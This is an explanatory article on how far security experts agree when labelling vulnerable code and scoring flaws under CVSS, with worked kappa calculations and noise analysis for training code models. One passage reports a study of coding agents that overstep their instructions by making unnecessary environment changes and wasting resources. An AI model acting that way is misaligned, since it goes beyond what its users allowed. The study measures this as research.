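# How consistent security experts are as a training signal for code models

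## What security experts judge and how their judgements reach a code model

Code models are language models that write, complete, review or repair software. Their developers want that software to contain few vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker do something the software's owner did not allow. To train a model to do this and test whether the training worked, developers need judgements about which code is vulnerable and how much each flaw matters. These judgements usually come from security professionals. They include researchers who hunt for flaws, analysts who score them, and maintainers, who are responsible for a software project and decide whether a reported flaw is a vulnerability and fix it. Their judgements become a training signal, the information that developers use to adjust a model. If two competent analysts label the same code differently, the model learns from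 contradictory labels.

Running the code would often give a firmer answer than asking an expert, because a working attack leaves little to argue about. But working attacks are scarce, so the label for most flaws rests on somebody's judgement. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's datasets, cites a finding that 78.9% of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities have no public proof-of-concept, a piece of code that demonstrates the attack. One benchmark team went through roughly 2,500 sources and 448 vulnerabilities and ended up with 23 working exploits.

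### Four questions about one flaw

In a hypothetical web application, customers of small firms can look up their invoices. A customer opens an account, logs in and types an invoice number into a search box. The application pastes the typed text into a query written in the database language SQL and sends it to its database. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of a number can change the query so that it returns everybody's invoices.

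This is SQL injection. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the US non-profit that keeps the main catalogue of software weaknesses, locates such a flaw at four points: where the code reads input from outside, where it incorrectly checks that input for dangerous characters, where it sends the finished query to the database server, and where the server processes the query. In the invented application, the database account can read invoices but cannot change or delete them.

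In triage, a maintainer receives an outsider's report of this flaw and has to decide whether the flaw is real. The maintainer tries the search box, sees other customers' invoices and confirms that it is.

A code reviewer may have to judge whether a search function is secure without seeing the rest of the application. The reviewer says it is insecure because it builds a query out of unchecked text. If another file in the application then starts rejecting anything except digits before passing the text on, the reviewer, who still sees only the function, gives the same answer. The maintainer's answer changes from insecure to secure, because an attacker's SQL can no longer reach the query. Both answers are consistent with MITRE's terms. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2009) describes a weakness as a general type of developer error, whatever the context, that can become a vulnerability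 in deployed software if it is somewhere attackers may reach.

If the code again lacks the digit check, an analyst has to rate the vulnerability's severity, or how much harm it could do if someone exploited it. The vulnerability exposes every invoice, but it damages nothing and an attacker needs an account, so medium seems a fair rating.

The remaining question, whether someone can or will exploit the flaw, has two parts. Exploitability is how feasible an attack is, and here it is high because any customer with a browser and some knowledge of SQL could carry one out. The probability that anyone will try may still be close to zero for an obscure product with a few dozen users. An expert asked only "is this exploitable?" may answer either part.

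An expert could judge that a flaw is real, that the code containing it is insecure, that its severity is medium, and that it is easy to exploit but unlikely to attract an attacker. A dataset with a single column headed "vulnerable" could record any one of these judgements.

### The public catalogues and the severity score

A few public catalogues record much of what experts have decided about vulnerabilities. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists types of weakness. SQL injection is CWE-89, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a page that other people view, is CWE-79. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a specific flaw in a specific product gets a separate identifier, a CVE, once it is public. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the CVE catalogue has one record per vulnerability, and partner organisations around the world assign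 and publish the records. The CVE Program counted more than 400 such partners in 40 countries at its 25th anniversary, so hundreds of organisations decide what counts as a vulnerability. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported in November that the year's disclosures had passed 100,000.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), copies these records within about an hour, and its analysts then add details such as severity scores and affected product versions (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Until April 2026, NIST aimed to analyse every CVE and gave its own score even where the submitting organisation had already given one. After submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely do either. New records will therefore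 seldom have scores from two organisations, which makes disagreement between them harder to see for anyone who builds training data from the NVD.

The scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It belongs to FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. Version 3.1 came out in June 2019 and version 4.0 in October 2023, but the NVD and vendors such as Microsoft still mostly used 3.1 when Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* appeared. A rater, the person or model assigning the score, answers eight questions about the flaw, which FIRST calls the base metrics. For the invoice flaw, the answers could be as follows.

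| Base metric | What the rater decides | Possible values | Invoice flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | From how far away an attacker can reach the flaw | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Network |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low, High | Low |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High | Low |
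| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something first | None, Required | None |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches components under a different security authority | Unchanged, Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information leaks | High, Low, None | High |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | High, Low, None | None |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can put the software out of service | High, Low, None | None |

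Raters record the answers in a vector string, here `CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N`. Each answer has a fixed number attached, and when Scope is Unchanged the formula is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place (a flaw with no impact scores 0)

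For the invoice flaw, Impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60, and Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or 2.84. Their sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 6.5. This is a medium score under FIRST's bands, which are none for 0, low from 0.1 to 3.9, medium from 4.0 to 6.9, high from 7.0 to 8.9 and critical from 9.0. But a second rater might reason that the login is no barrier because anyone can open an account, and set Privileges Required to None. That would raise the score to 7.5, which is high.

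Expert opinion also shaped the formula. FIRST's working group assigned metric values and severity bands to real vulnerabilities, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to tune the formula's parameters until the scores roughly reproduced the bands. The group accepted deviations of up to half a point, so a combination it considered high may score from 6.6 to 9.3. Two raters who agree on all eight answers will get the same score, but that score may fall outside the band the group intended.

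The base score also blurs two of the four questions. It counts ease of attack towards severity but leaves out the likelihood of attack, which FIRST handles in a separate, optional metric that most published scores omit. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) note in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* that FIRST warns against reading severity as risk.

FIRST expects software vendors, bulletin analysts and makers of security products all to produce CVSS scores. It intends scoring to be "agnostic to the individual and their organization", meaning that a score should depend on the flaw and not on who assigned it. Anyone who trains a model on these scores relies on that being true.

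### Five routes into a model

Expert judgements first reached code models through vulnerability detectors, which predict whether a piece of code is vulnerable. These models need thousands of labelled examples, and experts who read functions one at a time produce them slowly. Most dataset builders therefore use security fixes instead. Their scripts search many projects for changes in which a maintainer repaired a vulnerability, then label the old code vulnerable and the new code safe. Nong and colleagues write that this turned "an expert-judgment problem into a data-engineering one". The labels reflect the maintainer's judgement only indirectly. The maintainer decided that a report was real and that a certain change would deal with it, without deciding whether each function in the change was insecure. Yet every function that a fix touches may be labelled vulnerable, as the CVEfixes paper notes.

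A second route is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same request and a label marking the better one. An expert might judge a pair directly, for example by comparing a version of the invoice search that pastes the customer's text into the query with one that passes it to the database separately as plain data, and picking the latter. Developers can also make pairs second-hand, without asking anyone, by matching vulnerable code with its repaired version. Even direct preferences may have little to do with security. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), annotators typically compare code for efficiency, structure or adherence to best practices, and a label that marks only the better answer does not record which of these decided the choice.

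Some developers train the code model on the pairs directly. Others first train a reward model, which scores the code model's outputs during training in place of a human. In the usual method the reward model gives each answer a number, and the difference between two numbers stands for the probability that a rater would prefer one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' labels. The code model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model therefore applies what it learned from its raters, including their mistakes, to far more code than they read.

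Experts can also contribute to a reward model, the third route, by writing a rubric, a list of criteria such as "the code checks the user's role before it deletes a file", or by labelling code as secure or insecure. The rubric comes directly from experts, although a model often applies it. The labels are often second-hand. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), for example, took theirs from existing detection datasets in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. Static analyzers, tools that look for weaknesses in source code without running it, can also supply a reward, in which case the model learns from the judgement of whoever wrote the tool's rules. Experts are even less directly involved when a stronger "teacher" model does the judging. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) acknowledges that the teacher's security knowledge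 limits the quality of such training.

The fourth route is through benchmarks, where the expert's verdict serves as the reference label, the answer that counts as correct when developers score a model. Benchmarks influence models even when they aren't used for training, because developers use the results to choose between training methods and between models. The labels may come directly from experts who read the code, but many come from the same patch-based datasets that supply training data. Wu and colleagues, for instance, used PrimeVul and R2Vul both to train and to test their reward model. When training and test labels come from the same dataset, a model that learns the dataset's labelling errors can score higher by repeating them. Other benchmarks use an execution oracle, a test that runs the code and checks whether a defined security failure occurred, though people still have to define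 the failure.

The fifth route is through an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs in place of a human rater. Before developers trust a judge, they can have experts grade a sample of the same outputs and measure how often the judge agrees with them. These labels come directly from experts and are usually few, but they affect all the other grades because developers use them to choose the judge and its instructions. If the experts are unusually strict, developers will choose an unusually strict judge.

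### What a disagreement can mean

Suppose one reviewer labels the invoice search function insecure, another labels it secure, and the label is due to go into a training set. Before acting on the disagreement, the developer needs to know whether a label is wrong, the question was unclear, or information was missing.

One reviewer may have overlooked the line that pastes the text into the query, in which case that reviewer's label is wrong. Label errors are common in this field. Nong and colleagues cite audits that found label accuracy below 60% in widely used datasets.

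Two reviewers may also read the code correctly but disagree because they answered different questions, one whether the function follows safe practice and the other whether an attacker could do anything with it. Ambiguous security terms make this more likely. According to MITRE's FAQ, "buffer overflow" can mean a programmer's error, an attack or a consequence, depending on the speaker. The question may also leave the threshold for "insecure" unspecified. In an example from MITRE's glossary, randomness has to meet a far higher standard when it generates a cryptographic key than when it picks a greeting message. Reviewers who must set their own threshold will differ consistently across items in strictness, the general tendency to call more or fewer things insecure.

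The other possibility is that neither reviewer could have known whether the function is exploitable, because that depends on the digit check, which is in another file. Nong and colleagues report that in one large benchmark built from patches, roughly one CVE in six has a label that nobody can reliably infer from the code supplied with it. Identifying some flaws requires knowledge that isn't in any code, such as a firm's own rules about who may see which invoice.

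If one reviewer missed a line, five more would probably outvote them. If the question was unclear, the majority would show only which reading is more popular. If a second file was missing, all five would be guessing about it too.

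## How consistency between raters is measured

Security raters can be consistent in three ways. Two reviewers who both call the invoice search function insecure are consistent with each other, which researchers call inter-rater agreement. A reviewer who gives the function the same label today and in three months is consistent over time. Measuring this requires showing one person the same item twice, as Wunder and colleagues did with people who score vulnerabilities under CVSS. A reviewer whose label matches the benchmark's is consistent with a reference label.

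Agreement with a reference label is accuracy only if the label is right, though developers usually call it accuracy. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) asked eight experts to rate security threats to a payment protocol for AI agents. The resulting severity bands matched the reference in 111 of 120 ratings, or 92.5%. The reference came from one earlier rater, so the 92.5% measures how often the experts agreed with that person.

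Raters could be perfectly consistent in all three ways and still be wrong. If no reviewer of the invoice search function sees the digit check in the other file, they may all call the function exploitable, now and again next month, and their answers will match a benchmark label that one of them wrote. Menzner and Leidner (2026) warn in *Multi-Label Agreement* that agreement alone does not prove that labels are valid.

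Shared error is hard to recognise from labels alone. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three LLM judges compared pairs of answers on which a user had already voted. In the 2,351 comparisons where no judge called a tie, all three disagreed with the user 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened only 3.5% of the time. The judges may share a bias, or the user may sometimes have picked the worse answer, in which case three competent judges would all disagree with the vote. There is some evidence for bad votes. When the researchers compared whole systems, so that errors in single votes averaged out, the judges shared a wrong conclusion on only one of 23 pairs of systems.

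### Cohen's kappa, worked on the RiskyPy labels

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that some agreement happens by chance. Two raters who never read the code and each call a random 90% of functions secure would agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

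Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested ways to pass a static analyzer's warnings to a code model. They could not fairly score the results with the same analyzers, so they used an LLM judge, GPT-5.1, and checked it against two software engineering experts. The experts had eight and seven years of experience but were not described as security specialists. They independently labelled 50 programs that models had written for RiskyPy, a benchmark of 73 Python tasks. Both the experts and the judge were to count a program as secure if it had no vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task.

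One annotator was much more lenient than the other:

| | Strict annotator: secure | Strict annotator: insecure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient annotator: secure | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Lenient annotator: insecure | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

The annotators agreed on 15 + 18 = 33 programs, so:

P_o = 33/50 = 0.66

P_e = (30/50 × 17/50) + (20/50 × 33/50) = 0.204 + 0.264 = 0.468

κ = (0.66 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) = 0.361

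On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, this is "fair" agreement. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, James (2026) cautions that not everyone accepts the scale's thresholds and recommends reporting confidence intervals. With 50 programs, the standard large-sample formula gives a wide 95% interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.58, from "slight" to "moderate" agreement. The programs were also unusual because RiskyPy includes a task only if a static analyzer flagged a model's solution to it. The code therefore probably looks more suspicious than ordinary code, and experts might agree more often on ordinary code.

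The LLM judge agreed with the lenient annotator on 74% of the programs (κ = 0.463) and with the strict one on 72% (κ = 0.467), more often than the annotators agreed with each other. Much of this apparent advantage arises because there are only two labels, so the judge must match one annotator whenever the two differ. On the 17 disputed programs, it matched the lenient annotator nine times and the strict one eight times. On the 33 undisputed programs, it matched the annotators' shared label 28 times, or 84.9% (κ = 0.699). Any judge with that record on the undisputed programs would average 73% agreement with the two annotators, however it labelled the other 17.

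The judge departed from the annotators' shared label on five programs, usually by being more lenient. The only counts that fit all the reported percentages and kappas have it labeling 4 of the 18 programs that both annotators called insecure as secure, and 1 of the 15 that both called secure as insecure. It labeled 29 of the 50 programs secure, almost as many as the lenient annotator did. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that the judge's labels fall within the annotators' range of disagreement. This is true of the share of programs it labeled secure, though that share is at the lenient end of the range.

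### Choosing a coefficient

Cohen's kappa handles two raters and labels that have no order. Researchers use other coefficients for other kinds of data:

| Coefficient | Data it suits |
|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered labels from more than two raters, with the same number of labels for each item |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered labels, such as severity bands, from two raters; near misses earn partial credit |
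| Krippendorff's alpha | Ordered, unordered or numeric labels from any number of raters, even if some labels are missing |
| Gwet's AC1 and AC2 | Data in which one label is far more common than the rest; AC1 for unordered labels, AC2 for ordered ones |
| Finn's coefficient | Numeric ratings that vary little from item to item; it compares the spread of ratings within an item with the spread that random ratings would have |

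The choice of statistic can change the conclusion. Among the eight raters in Aviv and colleagues' study, pairs chose exactly the same severity band 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.802, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.520 to 0.978. Gwet's AC2 was 0.984, with an interval from 0.963 to 1.000. Someone who saw only the AC2 would conclude that the raters agreed almost perfectly, but the alpha's interval extends low enough to allow for quite mediocre agreement.

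Part of the reason AC2 came out so high is the credit it gives to near misses. The usual "quadratic" weights, which *PrivDev* (2026) sets out, are:

weight = 1 − (distance between the two ratings / length of the scale)²

On a four-band scale from low to critical, a disagreement between high and critical gets 1 − (1/3)², or 89%, of the credit for full agreement. This is reasonable if a one-band difference hardly matters, but misleading if a company fixes critical flaws at once and leaves high ones for a month. Aviv and colleagues applied the same weights to alpha, so the remaining gap between 0.802 and 0.984 comes from how the two coefficients estimate chance agreement.

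The way a coefficient estimates chance agreement also affects its value when raters differ in strictness. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies, while Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha pool the raters' labels. For two raters and unordered labels, alpha and Cohen's kappa are close only if the raters are about equally strict, although James describes them as equivalent. For the RiskyPy labels, alpha is 0.32 and Cohen's kappa is 0.36. Two raters who differ in strictness will agree less often by chance, so Cohen's formula subtracts less, and a dataset can get a slightly higher kappa because its raters had different standards.

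### When one label is rare

Most functions in a real code base contain no known vulnerability, which makes both raw agreement and kappa hard to interpret. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a study of coding agents that overstep their instructions. They compared several LLM judges' labels for 200 agent runs with the majority vote of three human annotators. The labels concerned misbehaviour rather than vulnerabilities, but the arithmetic is the same for two security experts as for a model and a human majority.

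Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human label in 98.0% of runs on whether the agent had made unnecessary changes to the computing environment, and equally often on whether it had wasted resources, but kappa was −0.01 for both questions. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human label slightly less often, in 96.5% of runs, on whether the agent had read the right files, but kappa was 0.85.

Do and colleagues explain in an appendix that violations of the environment and resource rules were rare. Nearly every label was "no violation", so chance agreement was already close to 1. An agreement of 98.0% means four disagreements in 200 runs. Suppose the humans reported violations in two runs and the judge reported them in two different runs:

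P_o = 196/200 = 0.98

P_e = (0.99 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.9802

κ = (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = −0.01

The appendix attributes the low kappas largely to a statistical artefact, the prevalence paradox, which is only partly convincing. With four disagreements in 200 runs, kappa can fall below zero only if the judge and the humans never reported a violation in the same run. In the example, a judge that never reported a violation would have agreed with the humans in 198 of the 200 runs, more than the real judge did. The 98.0% agreement is therefore no evidence that the judge can find violations, though with only a handful of violations, the kappa is not good evidence that it can't.

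Some statisticians prefer to use a different coefficient. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, regard the paradox as a defect of kappa and point to the advantages of Gwet's AC1. For two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of positive labels. In the example, p is 0.01, so chance agreement is about 0.02 and AC1 is 0.98, even though the two raters never found the same violation. Menzner and Leidner point out that AC1 can be positive even if raters assign a rare label independently of each other. They add that AC1 and kappa measure different things, so researchers should choose between them before seeing which is higher.

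For security labels, it helps more to report agreement on the rare label separately. Positive agreement is twice the number of items both raters flagged, divided by the total number of flags they raised. It is 0/4, or zero, in the example above, and 36/53, or 68%, for the "insecure" label in RiskyPy. Anyone who trains a model to find vulnerabilities should want this number and the number of vulnerable items it is based on.

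### From agreement to accuracy

A developer who trains on the RiskyPy labels would like to know how many of them are right. Agreement can answer this only with the help of assumptions. Suppose that every program has one correct label and that each annotator finds it with the same probability, a, whether the program is secure or insecure. Suppose also that one annotator's errors are independent of the other's. The two will then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

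a² + (1 − a)² = 0.66

a = (1 + √0.32) / 2 ≈ 0.78

Each rater would have mislabelled about 11 of the 50 programs. The equation also has a second solution, an accuracy of 0.22, because two raters who are usually wrong also agree often. Only evidence beyond the labels, such as the raters' record on cases with known answers, can rule out this second solution.

The table of labels contradicts the assumption of symmetric errors. If the annotators were equally accurate on secure and insecure programs, each would be equally likely to be the one who said "secure" when they disagreed, so the 17 disagreements would split like coin tosses. They split 15 to 2, and 17 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about once in 400 tries. The figure of 78% is therefore not a sound estimate of the two annotators' accuracy.

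It is also doubtful that the annotators make errors independently. People with similar training tend to know the same attacks and overlook the same ones, which raises their agreement without making them more accurate. If both annotators were wrong about 10 of the 33 programs on which they agreed, their average accuracy would be 63%, and their agreement would still be 66%.

Even without either assumption, as long as each program has a correct label, exactly one annotator is wrong about each of the 17 disputed programs. At least 17 of the 100 labels are therefore wrong, and the annotators' average accuracy is at most 83%. In general, the average accuracy of two raters choosing between two labels is at most (1 + P_o)/2. The lenient annotator could be right about all 50 programs and the strict one about only 33, or the other way round. Agreement statistics can't distinguish these cases, although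 the code models would be fairly safe in the first and would have produced insecure code two times out of three in the second.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kappa also says nothing about why raters disagree. A useful way to divide up the causes comes from *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy expert Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They use "noise" for unwanted variability in judgements that should be identical, and "bias" for the average error. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, summarise the relationship:

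Mean squared error = bias² + noise²

System noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is the steady difference between raters' averages, such as when one judge gives longer sentences than another or one security reviewer is stricter than another. Pattern noise is variation in how raters respond to particular cases. For example, two reviewers may call the same share of code insecure, but one is stricter about weak cryptography and the other about web flaws. Occasion noise is variation within one person's judgments, due to fatigue or time pressure for example. Wahid and colleagues count it as part of pattern noise, but it is worth measuring separately because more training in cryptography won't reduce variation caused by fatigue.

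Most of the disagreement in RiskyPy looks like level noise. The lenient annotator called 13 more programs secure than the strict one did. Even if both had ranked the programs identically from safest to riskiest and only drawn the line for "secure" in different places, they would have disagreed about 13 programs. This leaves 4 of the 17 disagreements for other causes. Without those four, kappa would still have been only 0.51. Each annotator labelled each program only once, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement is occasion noise.

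The variance formulas give a different impression when the labels are yes or no. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) applied the framework to AI benchmarks and found that labelling noise changed estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4 percent. It measured level noise as the standard deviation of the raters' average labels. If secure is 1 and insecure is 0, the RiskyPy annotators averaged 0.60 and 0.34, so level noise is 0.13 and its square is 0.017. System noise squared is the average variance between the two labels on a program. The labels differ on 17 of the 50 programs, each with a variance of 0.25, so the average is 0.085, and by this method strictness explains only a fifth of the noise.

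The discrepancy arises because a stricter threshold changes the labels of borderline programs but not clear ones, and the formulas count this uneven effect as pattern noise. They work better for numeric scores, where a strict rater can add a point to everything. For yes-or-no labels, counting the disagreements in each direction is safer.

Ambiguity and missing information do not belong in either formula. Disagreement counts as noise only if the raters should have given the same answer. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gives the example of two doctors with different diagnoses, at least one of whom must be wrong. But two reviewers who take "secure" to mean different things can give different answers and both be right. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) therefore models rating errors separately from items that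 have more than one defensible rating.

Lacking a necessary fact is a different problem from noise or bias. In an example from The Conversation, a fingerprint analyst who looks at the same print twice, with no other information, and reaches different verdicts is showing noise. If the analyst changes the verdict after hearing about ballistics evidence, Kahneman calls it bias, because the ballistics should not affect how a fingerprint looks. A code reviewer who changes a label after seeing the digit check shows neither, because the check is relevant to the verdict.

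These causes leave different traces, and each calls for its own test:

| Cause of disagreement | Trace in the labels | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise (strictness) | Disagreements between two raters run mostly one way | Compare how often each rater says "insecure" on the same items |
| Pattern noise | A rater departs from the others on certain types of flaw | Break disagreements down by rater and CWE type |
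| Occasion noise | A rater contradicts an earlier label | Show the same items again after a delay |
| Ambiguity | Different groups of raters split on the same items | Make the question more exact, or accept several answers |
| Missing information | Different groups of raters split on the same items | Supply the missing code or facts and ask again |

Disagreement caused by ambiguity can look the same as disagreement caused by missing information until someone tests for the cause. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with people, and with one another, mainly on texts that also divided human annotators. It attributes much of this to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions, which is plausible for the texts it covers. With code, the same pattern could also appear because the models and the human raters were all guessing about a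 file they had not seen.

Apparent differences in strictness can also be misleading. The lenient RiskyPy annotator may have required stronger evidence before calling a program insecure, or may have read "in the context of the task" to mean that the program's users could be trusted, while the strict annotator assumed one of them could be an attacker. Either would produce a split like 15 to 2. A developer could adjust statistically for a difference in standards, but would have to rewrite the question and collect the labels again if the annotators had read it differently.

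## How far experts agree on severity

Disagreement about severity is unusually easy to trace in CVSS because every score comes from eight recorded answers. Researchers can see which answer two raters disagreed on and how much it changed the score.

One large study is Holm and Afridi's *An expert-based investigation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2015). According to Wunder and colleagues' summary, 384 participants used CVSS version 2 to score vulnerabilities from the NVD, three given to everyone and seven picked at random by the researchers. In 38% of the evaluations, the participant's severity rating differed from the NVD's. This figure only compares participants with the NVD, so it doesn't show who was wrong or how often two participants agreed with each other.

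Wunder and colleagues' own survey can answer the second question. In the winter of 2020–21, they recruited 196 people who were using CVSS at the time and had done so for about six years on average. Each participant scored four flaws under version 3.1, working from short written descriptions. There were eight flaws in all:

- Two were cross-site scripting flaws in a teaching platform. In the "reflected" one, the victim has to click a malicious link. In the "stored" one, the attacker's script sits on a page and runs for anyone who visits it.
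- One was an SQL injection that only an administrator could carry out.
- Two were memory errors, in Adobe Acrobat and Google Chrome, that a malicious PDF could exploit.
- One was in a family of banking apps that did not check the bank server's certificate, so an attacker on the connection could impersonate the bank.
- Two were missing precautions that do no damage by themselves. One server revealed its software version (banner disclosure), and one router lacked HttpOnly, a setting that stops scripts from reading a login cookie.

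The study's dataset, *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, gives the number of raters who reached each severity band. The last column below shows the chance that two randomly chosen raters reached the same band, calculated from those counts.

| Flaw | Reference score | None | Low | Medium | High | Critical | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected scripting | 6.1 | 3 | 3 | 49 | 31 | 11 | 37% |
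| Stored scripting | 5.4 | 1 | 3 | 44 | 37 | 12 | 36% |
| SQL injection | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 52 | 20 | 39% |
| Banner disclosure | 5.3 | 9 | 6 | 68 | 11 | 3 | 51% |
| Acrobat | 7.8 | 0 | 2 | 25 | 65 | 7 | 50% |
| Chrome | 8.8 | 3 | 2 | 21 | 64 | 9 | 47% |
| Banking apps | 7.4 | 0 | 4 | 44 | 41 | 10 | 37% |
| Missing HttpOnly | 6.1 | 7 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 2 | 32% |

On average, two raters chose the same severity band 41% of the time. The reference scores come from the NVD or, for Acrobat and Chrome, from FIRST's worked examples. Raters chose a different band from the reference in 355 of 784 ratings, or 45%. Merging the bands into the three used in CVSS version 2 lowers this to 39%, almost exactly what Holm and Afridi found. The match may be partly luck, because the two studies used different flaws and different versions of CVSS.

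Wunder and colleagues chose types of flaw that experienced raters had told them cause disagreement, so 41% may be too low for vulnerabilities in general. But those types include the three most dangerous weaknesses on MITRE's 2022 list, and most participants said they often rate similar flaws. A better reason for caution is that participants worked alone. The median participant said that three people take part in a rating at work, and 55% said that colleagues always or often review their scores. Published scores may therefore be more consistent than the ones in this study.

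### Which answers differ

Wunder and colleagues focused on three of the eight questions: Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. They expected these to depend least on details missing from a short description. They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 when all raters agree and 0 when their answers vary as much as random ones would.

| Question | Flaw | Raters' answers | Reference answer | Finn |
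|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Chrome | 70 Network, 29 Local | Network | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector | Acrobat | 59 Local, 39 Network, 1 Physical | Local | 0.21 |
| Attack Vector | Banking apps | 66 Network, 29 Adjacent, 4 Local | Network | 0.75 |
| User Interaction | Reflected scripting | 73 Required, 24 None | Required | 0.25 |
| User Interaction | Stored scripting | 57 Required, 40 None | Required | 0.02 |
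| Scope | Reflected scripting | 59 Unchanged, 38 Changed | Changed | 0.04 |
| Scope | Stored scripting | 59 Unchanged, 38 Changed | Changed | 0.04 |
| Scope | SQL injection | 63 Unchanged, 34 Changed | Unchanged | 0.08 |
| Scope | Acrobat | 60 Unchanged, 39 Changed | Unchanged | 0.04 |
| Scope | Chrome | 62 Unchanged, 37 Changed | Unchanged | 0.05 |

The Attack Vector disputes are mostly about scoring conventions. In both the Acrobat and the Chrome case, a malicious PDF arrives over the internet and the victim's computer opens it. FIRST's examples count Chrome as Network because the browser fetches the file, and Acrobat as Local because a separate program opens the file after delivery. But the same examples recommend Network if the victim could load the file either over a network or from local media, and another document contains a further rule. A rater who chose Network for Acrobat may therefore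 have understood the attack correctly.

The same is true of the User Interaction metric for stored cross-site scripting. FIRST counts visiting the infected page as interaction, but 40 of the 97 raters evidently thought that an attack affecting every ordinary visitor requires nothing special from the victim.

Ratings of Scope, which records whether a flaw can harm components under a different security authority, look worse. The correct answer is Changed for the two scripting flaws and Unchanged for the other three, but between 35% and 39% of raters answered Changed for each of the five. For these flaws, a rater's answer on Scope therefore gives almost no information about which answer is correct.

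Raters in the dataset also split widely on questions that the study did not set out to test. They divided 51 to 48 on whether the Acrobat attack had low or high complexity. For reflected scripting, 35 said that the loss of confidentiality was high, 48 said low and 14 said none. Changing both confidentiality and integrity from low to high, while keeping the NVD's other answers, raises the severity score for reflected scripting from 6.1 to 9.3.

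Some of this disagreement comes from raters interpreting the scoring system differently. Asked how they judge impact, 121 of the 196 survey participants said they consider a realistic scenario, and 65 said they consider the reasonable worst case, as FIRST instructs. FIRST defines the Availability metric as covering only the running of the service, but 112 participants thought it also covers access to data. Raters who differ on such points will keep disagreeing however carefully they read the vulnerability description.

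A few raters also decided on a score first and then chose answers to produce it. FIRST's rules give a score of zero to anything that causes no damage, yet only 9 of 97 raters gave banner disclosure a severity of "none", and only 7 of 99 did so for the missing HttpOnly setting. One participant, rating one of these two, chose Physical as the Attack Vector just to get a low score. That answer misdescribes the attack, even if the final score is reasonable. Training a model to predict the eight answers would teach it such workarounds along with the honest answers.

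### How one disputed answer moves a score

The Acrobat flaw shows what a single disagreement costs. FIRST's answers for it are Local for Attack Vector, Low for Attack Complexity, None for Privileges Required, Required for User Interaction, Unchanged for Scope and High for all three kinds of impact. The impact part is the same whichever Attack Vector a rater chooses:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

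The other part depends on the Attack Vector, which counts as 0.55 for Local and 0.85 for Network:

Exploitability (Local) = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83

Exploitability (Network) = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

After rounding up, the score is 7.8 with a Local attack vector and 8.8 with a Network one. Both scores fall in the High band, so a dataset that stores only bands would not show this one-point disagreement.

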